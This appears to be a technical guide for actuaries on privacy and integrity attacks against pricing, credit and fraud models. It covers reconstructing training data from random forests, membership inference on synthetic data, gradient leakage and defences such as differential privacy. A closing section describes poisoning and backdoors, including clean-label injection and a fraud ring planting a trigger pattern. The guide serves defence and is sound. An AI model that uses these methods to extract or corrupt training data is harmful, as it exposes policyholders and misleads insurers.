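Survey statisticians routinely impute missing answers, which means predicting them from the other answers. An attribute inference attack may do no more than this. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, give the example of an attack that infers sex with 98% accuracy. If the targets are construction workers and 98% of construction workers are men, the attack has revealed nothing about any individual.

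To separate the two effects, the tester runs the same attack on people in the training data and on similar people whom the firm left out. The model cannot have stored anything about the people left out, so only the attack's extra success on people in the training data can come from stored individual records. Francis and Wagner credit Yeom and colleagues with the first use of this comparison for attribute inference.

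Fredrikson and colleagues had already run their attack on 853 patients outside the training data, where it was about three percentage points less accurate.

| Prediction of VKORC1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest variant | 36% |
| Attack on patients outside the training data | About 55% |
| Attack on patients in the training data | 58% |

Francis and Wagner conclude that the original study misjudged the risk, because 19 of the 22 points applied equally to patients who had never given their data. The remaining three points are about one and a half standard errors for samples of this size, though the gap persisted on average when the researchers repeated the split 100 times. I think the criticism is right about what the model had memorised, but it matters less to a patient whose genes somebody has guessed correctly, whether or not that patient had given their data.

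Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, asked how much an attacker gains from access to the target model. They trained a neural network to impute the missing field without using the target model, then multiplied the network's probabilities by the target model's confidence in the known outcome.

| Share guessed correctly | Census: gender | Census: race | Hospital: gender | Hospital: ethnicity |
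|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation without the model | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Imputation combined with the model's answers | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

The model added between one and five points, but this attacker had plenty of data from the same population. In another experiment, the researchers took the 100 hospital patients each method considered most likely to be Hispanic and counted how many were. With 5,000 records to learn from, imputation was correct for 62% of them and a white-box attack, which uses the network's internals, for 64%. With only 50 records, imputation fell to 24%, while the white-box attack was still correct for 50%.

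That result matters for insurers because they often hold the best data on an unusual group, such as people with a rare illness. An outsider can use a model fitted to those data to learn facts about the group that no public source contains, and then apply them to any member of the group. The comparison between people inside and outside the data will not detect this, so the tester also needs to compare the attack with the best prediction an outsider could make without the model.

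Averages can mislead here, as they do in membership tests. Suppose a tester hides the smoking field for 5,000 policyholders in the training data and 5,000 outside it, and the attack guesses it correctly for 62% of the first group and 61% of the second. The gap is about one standard error and looks harmless. But if 95 of the attack's 100 most confident guesses are correct in the first group and only 70 in the second, the model is exposing some of the policyholders in its training data. Francis and Wagner built a measure that accounts for such small groups. In their experiments on moderately anonymised data, over a quarter of the attacks were a risk by this measure but safe by the older, average-based one. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) shows that attackers can rank groups of records by how exposed they are, and so target the most exposed.

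### Rebuilding the training data from a random forest

A decision tree file normally contains more than prediction rules. In the widely used software library scikit-learn, each node of a classification tree also stores how many training records of each class reached it. Suppose a lender fits two trees to four loans, using three yes-or-no fields that record whether the borrower had missed a payment, owned a home, and wanted the money for a business.

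| Tree | Group | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No missed payment | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Missed payment | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Tenant | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Homeowner, personal loan | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Homeowner, business loan | 1 | 1 |

Neither of the borrowers who repaid had missed a payment. Both owned a home, and one of them had a business loan. Both defaulters had missed a payment. One was a homeowner with a business loan and the other was a tenant. Of the 12 field values, only the purpose of the tenant's loan is still unknown, and a third tree that splits on loan purpose would reveal it.

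With more loans, it becomes hard to tell which record in one tree corresponds to which record in another. Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, gave this matching problem to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Here, it searches for records that match every count in every tree. The attacker needs the complete model file, including the counts, and must know what values each field can take.

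The researchers tested the attack on American criminal justice records, census incomes and credit card defaults, after converting every field to yes-or-no values. In most experiments, they trained the forest on 100 records. When every tree used all the records, the solver recovered all three datasets from the deepest forests without error. This took less than three minutes on average for the credit card data and a forest of 100 trees.

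However, forests usually fit each tree to records drawn at random with replacement, as scikit-learn does by default. A record may therefore be used several times in one tree and not at all in another. The solver must infer these repetitions, and it recovered about 90% to 95% of the field values, including some that would be easy to guess. That figure excludes failed runs. On the credit card data with 100 trees of unlimited depth, the solver found no possible dataset within its five-hour limit in four runs out of five.

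A large training set gives more protection than resampling. Without resampling, the solver took about 46 minutes to recover 400 credit card records and 1.7 hours to recover 500, and the time grew roughly with the number of records to the power 2.4. If that held for a portfolio of 100,000 loans, the attack would take about 65 years on the same computer. This extrapolation goes far beyond the sizes tested, and solvers keep improving, but a large retail portfolio is not at risk from this method today, although a forest fitted to 400 large liability claims could be.

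A forest that predicts poorly can still be vulnerable, because the attack uses the counts and does not depend on the model's accuracy. Some of the forests from which the attack recovered all the training data were right on only 56% of new cases. An attacker who already knows some of the fields for every record recovers the others more accurately, even with resampling. Adding noise to the counts does not fully solve the problem. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) found that all the noise-protected forests it tested leaked data to a similar attack if they still predicted usefully.

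The recovered rows contain no names. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) distinguishes re-identification, or finding out whom a record describes, from learning a confidential fact. A row with only income and debt may fit thousands of people, while a motor insurance record with an exact age, a postcode and an unusual car may fit only one.

### Sending a model file to a vendor or reinsurer

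A quote page returns one price per application but doesn't show how many past customers fell into the same group. Even someone who copied a forest exactly through its explanations, as Khouna and colleagues did, would have the splits but not these counts. Ferry and colleagues leave the problem of working without counts to future research.

A vendor or reinsurer that receives the model file has the counts and can run the solver for as long as it likes, without making requests that the insurer could notice or limit. If it keeps the file, it can try again years later with a better solver. An actuary who approves the transfer should open the file and list what it stores, as with the saved responses from the quote page.

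What the file stores depends on the type of model:

- **Boosted trees** made with XGBoost store each node's weight, the same sum of p(1 − p) that the minimum child weight limits. With a starting default rate of 5%, a weight of 4.75 in the first tree means that 100 records reached the node.
- **A GLM** can be reduced to its relativities. Pricing teams often attach the number of policies and claims behind each one, though, and a detailed cross-tabulation of those gives a recipient the same kind of evidence as the counts in a tree.
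- **Tabular foundation models** keep customers' records as context, and nearest-neighbour models store them too, so sending the whole fitted object can amount to sending the data.

### Synthetic policyholder data

Some firms share synthetic data instead of a model or real records. They train a generator on real policyholders' records and use it to produce artificial records with similar statistics, which a vendor can use to test software or a university can study. The file is not necessarily anonymous, even though no row describes a real customer.

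The usual privacy check for synthetic data is the distance to the closest record (DCR). For each synthetic record, the tester finds the most similar training record and measures how much the two differ, for example by counting the fields that don't match. The tester does the same for real records kept out of training. The synthetic data passes if its closest 5% of records are no nearer to the training data than the closest 5% of held-out records. This check detects little besides the copying of whole customer records.

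*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak that the distance-to-closest-record (DCR) test misses. Only one person in the paper's census data came from "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic files when the generator's training data included the person, and in none when it did not. Anyone who knew the person could therefore tell from that value whether they were in the training data. But every file passed the test, because the synthetic rows containing the value differed from the real person in most other fields and so were not the closest rows to that person. A motor insurer has the same problem if only one of its policyholders drives a particular rare car.

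The researchers generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets with three older kinds of generator, and nearly all passed the distance check. They then ran membership attacks using shadow generators trained with and without each target record. For one generator, they attacked all 1,000 training records, and the AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 of them and at least 0.6 for 200. Files that failed the distance check were no easier to attack than files that passed, so the check is a poor way even to compare their risk.

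### The MIDST challenge

Many newer generators are diffusion models. During training, the software adds random noise to real records and a neural network learns to remove it. To create a new record, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, held a public competition, ending in February 2025, to attack such generators. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

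The organisers used records from a Czech bank and trained each generator on 20,000 transactions. The 71 participants were given a set of real transactions, half of them from the training data, and had to identify which ones those were. They also got 30 practice cases with the answers. A real attacker would have to build such cases. The table shows the winning team's scores. At a false positive rate of 10%, random guessing would find 10% of the transactions that were in the training data.

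| What the attacker had | Data | Members found | A flag multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data and the generator | One table | 46% | 4.6 |
| Synthetic data and the generator | Linked tables | 35% | 3.5 |
| Synthetic data only | One table | 25% | 2.5 |
| Synthetic data only | Linked tables | 23% | 2.3 |

If an attacker initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a transaction was in the data, a flag raises that to 22% when the attacker has only the synthetic table, and to 34% when the attacker also has the generator. This leaks information, but it is weak evidence about any one transaction. An attacker might learn more about a bank customer by combining their many transactions, but the challenge did not test this.

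Measuring at a 10% false positive rate also hides the cases where the attack identifies members with near certainty. Yao and colleagues ran the winning attacks on ten generators of each of two types, and every synthetic dataset passed the distance check. With access to a single-table generator, the attack found over 20% of the members without wrongly flagging anyone. With only the synthetic data, it still found more than 5% in most cases. Each test used 200 non-members, so the true false positive rate could be as high as about 1.5% even when no one was wrongly flagged.

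A weak test can easily give false reassurance. The winners, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), report in *Winning the MIDST Challenge* that they first tried a leading attack designed for image generators, which did little better than guessing. They then measured how accurately the generator removed 300 different samples of noise, at seven noise levels, from each record. A small neural network learned which patterns of errors indicated that a record was in the training data, and it achieved an AUC of 0.79 on the single-table generators.

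### Testing a synthetic file before release

A recipient usually has only the synthetic file and perhaps some real data about similar people. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, tested eight attacks that need nothing more, on nine types of generator and 57 datasets. One attack mixes the synthetic records with an equal number of real reference records and finds the target's nearest neighbours. If 14 of the nearest 20 are synthetic and six are real, the ratio of 2.3 suggests that the generator produced too many records like the target's, perhaps because the target was in its training data. This attack had the highest AUC more often than any other, but in only 16% of the runs. Combining several attacks gave more consistent results, so a firm should not rely on a single attack.

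*MIA-EPT* (2025) uses attribute inference to test membership. The attack trains models on the synthetic data to predict each field from the others, then uses the pattern of their errors on a real record to infer whether that record was in the generator's training data. It came second in the challenge for attacks on linked tables without access to the generator.

The firm also has to decide whether it is releasing a file or a generator. Many commercial products let users generate as many datasets as they like or request more records of a chosen kind. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) argues that a claim of anonymity should then cover everything someone could extract from the generator, not just one file. If an insurer has only one policyholder with a particular rare car, 10,000 more synthetic records for drivers of that car could reveal much more about that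 person than a single synthetic file would.

### Models trained jointly by several firms

Federated training lets several firms build one model, for example to detect fraud, without pooling their records. Each firm calculates how its data would change the model and shares only that update, but the update can reveal the data. In a logistic regression, a single record's update is (p − y) for the intercept and (p − y) times each input for the other coefficients, where p is the predicted probability of default and y is 1 for a default. For a defaulted business loan with an income of £30,000 and a debt ratio of 30%, the small scorecard used earlier gives −0.802, −24.07, −24.07 and −0.802. Dividing the other numbers by the first returns the inputs 30, 30 and 1, and the minus sign shows that the borrower defaulted. Firms normally combine many records in each update, so an attacker has to search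 for a set of records that would produce it. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) did this for neural networks and recovered large parts of the data with over 90% accuracy, even with 128 records in each batch. *TimberStrike* (2025) describes a different attack, on boosted trees. One participant uses another firm's first tree to work out how many of that firm's records fall in each group and with what outcomes, then uses the later trees to narrow down the values of each field.

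## Reducing what a model reveals about its training data

If a test shows that a model leaks information about its training data, the firm can reduce each customer's influence on the model, restrict what outsiders see, or add random noise that provably limits the leak. Adding noise reduces accuracy the most, so it makes sense to try the other measures first.

### Cheap measures

Actuaries already reduce the influence of individual customers when they apply credibility weighting. For the rare vehicle with 21 policies, each driver's claims have a weight of 1/21, and a £5,000 claim raises that driver's predicted cost by about £219. If the tariff gives the vehicle's own experience a weight of n/(n + 200) for n policies, and the rest to the wider vehicle group, each driver's weight falls to about 1/221 and the same claim adds about £21. The estimate probably improves too, because 21 policies are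 too few to price from. Penalised regression shrinks all the coefficients in a similar way.

Removing a field leaves fewer customers with a unique combination of values, and the actuary can refit the model without it to measure how much accuracy the model loses. In tree models, larger leaves and shallower trees have an equivalent effect, and in earlier tests they reduced accuracy only slightly.

Rounding the output gives limited protection. For the borrower whose estimated default probability was 10% without their loan in the training data and 19.8% with it, rounding to the nearest percentage point changes almost nothing. Rounding hides small effects, which an attacker could hardly have used, and leaves large ones visible. Someone who can request many quotes can also reduce the effect of rounding by combining the rare vehicle with different ages and areas. Each premium is then rounded by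 a different amount, and the errors average out. Returning only a decision gives more protection than rounding, as the attack on the German loans showed.

The firm should also keep the model file to itself and let partners send applications to a scoring service. If it has to hand over the file, it should first delete the stored counts. Access inside the firm matters too. *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (2019) treats a model as released once it is in a company-wide model store, because developers who aren't allowed to see the data can open the model.

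### Disclosure rules for a fitted tree

Research data centres let academics analyse confidential records on site and check every table or regression before releasing it. Preen and Smith took their three checks on tree models from these centres' rules. The rules require at least ten more records than fitted parameters, set a minimum group size, k, and forbid any group whose members all have the same outcome. Preen and Smith test for such groups by requiring every predicted probability to be at least k divided by the number of training records.

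Suppose an insurer fits one tree to 400 large liability claims to predict which will go to court, and sets k at 10.

| Leaf | Claims | Went to court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 27 (15%) | Pass |
| B | 120 | 54 (45%) | Pass |
| C | 64 | 40 (63%) | Pass |
| D | 29 | 29 (100%) | Fail: certain outcome |
| E | 7 | 3 (43%) | Fail: fewer than 10 claims |

The tree has four splits, each with a field and a threshold, and five leaf values. That makes 13 parameters, so it passes the first check easily. A forest of 100 such trees would have 1,300 parameters for 400 claims and would fail.

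Leaf D fails because it gives settling out of court a probability of zero, which is below the threshold of 10/400, or 2.5%. Anyone who knows that a claimant belongs there also knows that the claim went to court. Merging D with C gives 93 claims, of which 74% went to court, and merging E with B gives 127, of which 45% did. The average log loss on the training data rises from 0.514 to 0.541. Some of that increase is a real loss of accuracy, since 29 out of 29 is unlikely to be chance.

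In a boosted model, the relevant group is everyone who receives the same final score. A model with hundreds of trees may give nearly every customer a unique score, so the tester has to round the scores, for example to the nearest percentage point, and count the customers who share each rounded value. The firm should then publish scores only to that precision.

Free software automates much of this. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes a toolkit that warns about risky settings before training and runs simulated attacks afterwards. An example report in AI-SDC's documentation for the toolkit lists a minimum leaf size of 1, below the recommended minimum of 5, as one reason for refusing release. AI-SDC's *Structural Attack* page describes the checks on fitted trees and a rule that flags settings among the riskiest fifth in Preen and Smith's experiments.

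A model can pass these checks and still be unsafe, as the earlier membership tests showed. The checks also cover only one release at a time. If leaf B covers 127 claims with 57 court cases in one version and 128 with 58 in the next, an outsider who knows that only one claim was added can compare the versions and learn that it went to court.

### Differential privacy and the limit it sets

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a release, whatever else they know. Near and Darais (2023), in the draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one individual's data. A random procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

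Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that the outputs are almost equally likely with or without the person. δ allows for rare failures of the guarantee.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D include the person and D′ leave them out, and let S be all the outputs that would lead an attacker to flag the person as a member. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the attack's true positive rate and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false positive rate, so

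true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

If δ is negligible, a flag from any attack, including those not yet invented, can multiply the odds that a record was in the training data by at most e^ε.

| ε | Highest true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate | A prior probability of 10% rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 69% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 99.7% |

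At ε = 8 the formula gives a limit of 298%, which is no help because a probability can't exceed 100%. Swapping D and D′ in the definition gives a limit of 99.97%, which is no more useful.

δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people. Near and Darais point out that a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen person's full record can still satisfy the definition if δ is larger than that. For the imaginary group's 200,000 motor policies, the fraction is 0.000005, so even a δ of 0.00001, a common choice, would allow it.

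The guarantee covers only what a person's own record adds, so even with a tiny ε, the colleague in the earlier example could still work out from a £24 premium that someone probably smokes.

### What noise does to claims tables

The Laplace mechanism, the simplest way to satisfy the definition, adds a random number z to the answer. The density of z is exp(−|z|/b)/(2b), where b = Δ/ε and Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one person can change the answer. If each person has at most one claim, Δ is 1 for a claim count. Removing a claimant from a cell with 20 claims then moves the centre of the distribution of the published count from 20 to 19, which changes the density at any value by a factor of at most e^(1/b) = e^ε.

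The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × Δ/ε. For a claim count at ε = 1 it is 1.4, or 7% of a cell with 20 claims. That matters little for pricing, because the number of claims varies by chance anyway. If it follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20, its standard deviation is 4.5, and the noise raises that to 4.7.

Claim costs are much harder to protect, because the noise has to be large enough to hide the largest possible claim. If the insurer caps each claim at £50,000, the noise added to a total has a standard deviation of about £71,000.

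| Cell | Total cost at £3,000 a claim | Noise on the count | Noise on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims | £60,000 | 7% | 118% |
| 200 claims | £600,000 | 0.7% | 12% |
| 2,000 claims | £6,000,000 | 0.07% | 1.2% |

A lower cap reduces the noise, and actuaries already have a way to apply one, which is to cap claims in each cell and spread the excess over the whole portfolio as a large-loss loading. Suppose the insurer uses half of ε for cell totals with claims capped at £10,000 and half for a single portfolio total for the layer from £10,000 to £50,000. The noise in each cell falls to about £28,000, or roughly 5% of the total for a cell with 200 claims. The noise in the upper layer is about £113,000, or 0.2% of the portfolio's £60 million of claims.

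The insurer has to choose the cap without looking at the data, because a cap equal to the largest claim reveals that claim. It also has to take the list of cells from a source outside the data, such as an industry catalogue of vehicles, and publish a noisy count even for empty cells. Otherwise, if a rare car appears in the table, readers can tell that somebody insures one.

Each further table uses up more of the privacy budget. A policyholder appears in only one age band, so all the bands can share one ε, but the same person also appears in the tables for area, vehicle and every other factor. Splitting ε = 1 equally over 40 one-way tables adds noise with a standard deviation of 57 to each claim count. Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of the number of tables, and a standard deviation of about 20 would give the same limit on membership attacks at a 0.1% false positive rate. Noise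 of that size is 1% of the claim count for a level with 2,000 claims, but as large as the count itself for a level with 20.

### Adding noise during training

Models trained in many small steps can use noisy gradients. At each step the software draws a random batch of records and works out how each one would change the coefficients. It scales down any change longer than a limit C, adds Gaussian noise to the sum, and updates the model with the result. Alrawajfeh and colleagues write the noisy average as

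(1/B) × [sum of clipped gradients + σ × ξ],

where B is the expected batch size, σ sets the amount of noise and ξ is a vector of standard normal random numbers.

Take the defaulted business loan on the small scorecard, with income divided by £200,000 and the debt ratio by 100 points. Its gradient for the intercept, income, ratio and purpose is −0.802 × (1, 0.15, 0.30, 1), which has length 1.17. With C = 1, the software shrinks the gradient to length 1, giving (−0.69, −0.10, −0.21, −0.69). If σ is 5 and the batch has 1,000 loans, the noise in each component of the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of 0.005, while this loan contributes at most 0.0007. The software then has to add up the privacy loss over all the training steps.

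Boosting is harder to protect. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that each tree depends on the errors of the earlier ones, so the privacy losses add up along the sequence. Choosing a split at an exact value from the data also leaks that value. Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026), in *MammothDP*, build on a method that avoids the second problem by choosing every split at random, without looking at the data. Only the leaf values then depend on customers. Without noise, a leaf's value is

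−(sum of gradients)/(sum of second derivatives + λ),

where λ is a penalty that shrinks small leaves. The private version clips the gradients and second derivatives and adds Gaussian noise to both sums.

If a leaf holds 100 borrowers with a current estimated default probability of 5%, and ten of them default, the gradients sum to −5 and the second derivatives to 4.75, so with λ = 1 the leaf's value is 0.87. If the noise added to the gradient sum has a standard deviation of 2, an error of one standard deviation would move that value to 0.52 or 1.22. With 10,000 borrowers and the same default rate, the same error would move the value by only 0.004. Private boosting therefore needs large leaves, which also help with the disclosure checks.

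Once a model is private, using it does not consume any more of the privacy budget, so a lender can score any number of applicants. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) applies the same rule to explanations, with the example of a bank customer who asks for a higher card limit. The rule covers only explanations computed from the private model alone. A method that compares the applicant with real past customers uses the data again, so it needs its own share of the budget.

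### Noise at the point of collection

An insurer may want to know a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, only to check that its prices do not discriminate. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) uses randomised response, which randomly changes some answers before they are stored. For a yes-or-no attribute at ε = 1, each stored answer is true with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, so it is only weak evidence of a person's true attribute.

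The insurer knows the error rate and can correct for it. If 30% of 10,000 policyholders have the attribute, about 40.8% of the stored answers will be "yes". The insurer subtracts the 26.9% that would appear if nobody had it, then divides by 46.2% to recover the 30%. The standard error is 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so the insurer needs about five times as many policyholders for the same precision.

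### Measured losses on credit and insurance data

Alrawajfeh and colleagues compared ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression trained on noisy gradients, and PrivTab, their own private foundation model. They state privacy as μ instead of ε. For an attack with a 0.1% false positive rate, μ = 0.1 limits the true positive rate to 0.14%, μ = 0.4 to 0.36% and μ = 1.6 to 6.8%. The table gives the AUC.

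| Data | Ordinary regression | Private, μ = 0.1 | Private, μ = 0.4 | Private, μ = 1.6 | PrivTab, μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 0.742 | 0.713 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.750 |
| Home-equity credit lines | 0.758 | 0.772 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.785 |
| German Credit | 0.720 | 0.641 | 0.688 | 0.710 | 0.707 |
| Caravan insurance purchases | 0.738 | 0.556 | 0.614 | 0.656 | 0.692 |

The loss is severe on the caravan data, where buyers are rare, and, under strong privacy, on German Credit, which has only 1,000 loans. On the card data it hardly changes with μ, so most of it probably comes from clipping or tuning rather than the noise. On the home-equity data the private regression did better than the ordinary one, which suggests that the ordinary one was poorly tuned. The table is therefore only a rough guide to the loss that privacy causes.

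The AUC also doesn't measure whether predicted probabilities are accurate, which matters more to actuaries. On the card data at μ = 0.4, the private regression had a log loss of 0.951, against 0.455 for the ordinary one. That is worse than the 0.693 from giving every borrower a 50% chance of default. The private regression still ranked borrowers reasonably well, but its probabilities were useless for setting an interest rate. PrivTab scored 0.450 and a private neural network 0.457, so the problem came from how this regression was trained, not from differential privacy itself. An actuary who tries a private model should compare predicted with actual default rates before looking at the AUC.

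PrivTab also removes the need to keep customers' records in a foundation model's context. It turns the records into a noisy summary once, and the firm can then delete them from the scoring system. On health data, a membership attack had an average AUC of 0.515 against PrivTab at μ = 0.4, compared with 0.752 against TabPFN.

### Small groups lose most

The noise is the same size whether a cell holds 20 claims or 2,000, so the relative error is largest for small groups. Near and Darais show population counts by race for one American census district. At ε = 1, the 95% error range for the smallest group was larger than the group. They also trained classifiers on census data with ε between 0.02 and 0.10. At every setting, the classifiers were much less accurate for minority races than for the majority. They do not report the accuracy gap without noise, so part of it may have other causes.

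Adding noise makes an insurer's prices less accurate for people with rare vehicles, unusual jobs or uncommon medical histories, who are also the most exposed in a membership attack. Merging small levels before adding noise reduces the error but charges different risks the same premium. The actuary should compare actual with expected claims for each small group, with and without the noise. This comparison should be done inside the firm because it uses the real data.

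Differential privacy also gives little protection to a group whose members all have the same outcome. Preen and Smith note that the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the group. At ε = 1 per person, the 29 claimants in leaf D have a much weaker joint guarantee of ε = 29, and a differentially private model may well reveal that all of them went to court. The check for outcomes that are certain is therefore still necessary.

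### Regularisation or a guarantee

Many researchers doubt that differential privacy's guarantee justifies its drawbacks. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) compared defences on neural networks. Differential privacy with ε = 2.38 cut the attack's AUC to 0.504, but it significantly reduced accuracy and lengthened training. A strong regularisation penalty gave nearly the same protection with much better accuracy. Jebreel and Sánchez also cite studies in which ordinary precautions against overfitting, especially in combination, made attacks much less successful.

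Regularisation can make a model much less accurate, though. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025), increasing the penalty on an image classifier reduced its accuracy from 76% to 65% and then to 55%, and the paper concludes that a penalty strong enough to protect the data is generally impractical. It reaches an equally negative conclusion about differential privacy for models trained from scratch. These experiments used neural networks, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a tariff with a few hundred parameters and 200,000 policies would lose.

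The objection in principle to regularisation is that it is known to work only against attacks someone has tried, and a firm cannot recall a model file when a better attack appears. Differential privacy with ε = 2.38 and a negligible δ ensures that no future attack can find more than 1.1% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. But this advantage holds only when ε is small. Jebreel and colleagues call differential privacy a rigorous defence if firms apply it meaningfully. At ε = 8, the firm is again relying on attack tests, and it has also lost accuracy to the added noise.

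For a pricing or credit model that stays on the firm's own servers, regularisation and a membership test are usually the better choice, because the firm can limit queries, repeat the test when attacks improve and withdraw the model if it fails. The case for differential privacy is strongest when a release is permanent and the data are sensitive, as with a published claims table, a synthetic file or a model of declined life applicants sent to a reinsurer.

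### Judging a vendor's claim

NIST's guidelines are meant to help buyers assess vendors' promises. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. The final version, by Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025), keeps the draft's two main tools, a list of privacy hazards and a pyramid. In the draft, ε is at the top of the pyramid, above the unit of privacy, the algorithm and its implementation, and the security of the data. A weakness at any level undermines the levels above it.

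A buyer should first ask for all the parameters. The draft describes one guarantee that a vendor could state either as ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01 or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. The first looks stronger only because its δ is so large. According to the draft, ε values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases, while many real systems have used values up to 20, and values near the top of that range do not always protect people.

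The guarantee also depends on what counts as one unit. If a vendor protects each row with ε = 1 and a policyholder has a row for each of five years, that person's guarantee weakens to ε = 5. At a 0.1% false positive rate, an attack could then find up to 15% of such people instead of up to 0.27%. Refitting also weakens the guarantee. Four quarterly models fitted to the same customers at ε = 1 give a total of ε = 4 by the simple rule of adding the values.

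The stated ε should also cover everything the vendor did with the data. Trying many settings and keeping the best one can raise ε by a factor of two to three, according to research that Kirschte and colleagues cite. Scaling the inputs by their real minimum and maximum leaks those values. If the insurer has already published exact claims tables from the same data, adding noise to a later release does not protect the people in those tables.

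Finally, software may leak more than the mathematical guarantee allows. With ε = 0.1 and a 0.2% false positive rate, an attacker should be able to detect an extra training record at most about 0.22% of the time. Kirschte and colleagues detected it 29% of the time using only the time taken to train a boosted model. The test was extreme, with 30,000 trees and only about three records, and the attacker had to observe the training. The result is a stronger reason to keep outsiders away from the training process than to reject private boosting. Someone who can make the system repeat a calculation with fresh noise can also average the noise away. Near and Darais recommend using well-tested libraries instead of custom code.

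A membership test on the delivered model can disprove a vendor's privacy claim but not confirm it. Suppose a vendor claims ε = 1 per person, and the insurer's attack flags 40 of 2,000 members and 10 of 10,000 non-members. The true positive rate is 2% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is more than seven times the highest true positive rate possible under the claim. The insurer should refuse the model until the vendor explains the result.

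## Guarding the training data against corruption

A record that influences a model enough to expose the person it describes can also change the model's predictions for other people. Every refit gives outsiders a chance to alter the model this way, because the new training data include whatever they have submitted since the last refit.

### Routes into the training data

Most of the training data come from the firm's own business. The public submits applications, quote requests and claims, and brokers and branches supply more data. Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* that altering the records of a single branch could be enough for an attack. Data bought from a supplier will contain any errors or alterations the supplier missed.

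In a fraud model, even the recorded outcome depends partly on judgement, because staff decide which claims to mark as fraud. A handler who clears friends' false claims therefore trains the model to treat such claims as honest. A pre-trained component, such as a model that analyses photographs of damage, can arrive with a backdoor, as Swiss Re warns. Checking the firm's own records would not reveal it.

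### Flipped labels, injected records and backdoors

Label flipping changes recorded outcomes but not the inputs. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, gives the example of an attacker who reverses the default labels on chosen past borrowers so that the lender later approves similar high-risk loans. The attack requires access to stored outcomes, so it suits an insider.

An outsider can more easily inject records, by taking out policies or loans with chosen characteristics. The outcomes may be true. For example, a borrower who states a false purpose and then repays leaves a record with a false input and a correct label. Researchers call attacks that alter only the inputs clean-label poisoning. *SAGE* (2026) notes that such attacks pass inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label.

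A backdoor makes a model give a chosen score to applications with a rare pattern, while hardly changing other applicants' scores. Suppose 30 members of a fraud ring take out 13-month loans for boat repairs and all repay. If the model learns that this combination is safe, the ring can use it to get much larger loans that it never intends to repay.

### Automated quotes that look like lost customers

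Training data can be poisoned without anyone intending harm. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 genuine quote requests in one segment at a price of £500 and sells 1,000 policies, a conversion rate of 10%. Competitors' scrapers and other software request another 5,000 quotes and buy nothing. The recorded conversion rate is then 1,000 sales from 15,000 quotes, or 6.7%.

Suppose also that each policy costs £450 in claims and expenses, and that the log-odds of a sale fall by 1/45 for every extra pound. On these assumptions, £500 is the most profitable price. But an insurer that aims for 10% conversion will think it has become too expensive. Under its demand model, raising the odds from 1/14 to 1/9 means adding ln(14/9) = 0.44 to the log-odds, which requires a price cut of 0.44 × 45, or about £20.

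| | At £500 | At £480 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion among genuine customers | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| Conversion in the insurer's data | 6.7% | 9.8% |
| Policies sold | 1,000 | 1,477 |
| Profit | £50,000 | £44,300 |

The cut costs the insurer 11% of its profit. But measured conversion rises almost exactly as the model predicted, so the pricing team will probably conclude that the model was right.

Automated quotes do less harm to an insurer that maximises profit than to one that aims for a conversion rate, provided the quotes are spread evenly over its prices. They then lower estimated demand without much changing its estimated sensitivity to price, and the model recommends a price cut of less than £2. Uneven traffic does more damage. Suppose the insurer tests prices of £490 and £510 on 5,000 genuine customers each, and all the automated quotes fall in the £510 group. Customers will seem more than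 two and a half times as sensitive to price as they are, and the model will recommend a price of about £473, which reduces true profit by 22%.

### The experiments at Debeka

The German insurer Debeka and two universities in Koblenz tested attacks on insurance models. Kühlem, Mauthe and colleagues (2024) presented the work, *Security evaluation of Deep Neural Networks and Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, at the spring meeting of the European Network for Business and Industrial Statistics (ENBIS). The full paper gives figures only for backdoor attacks.

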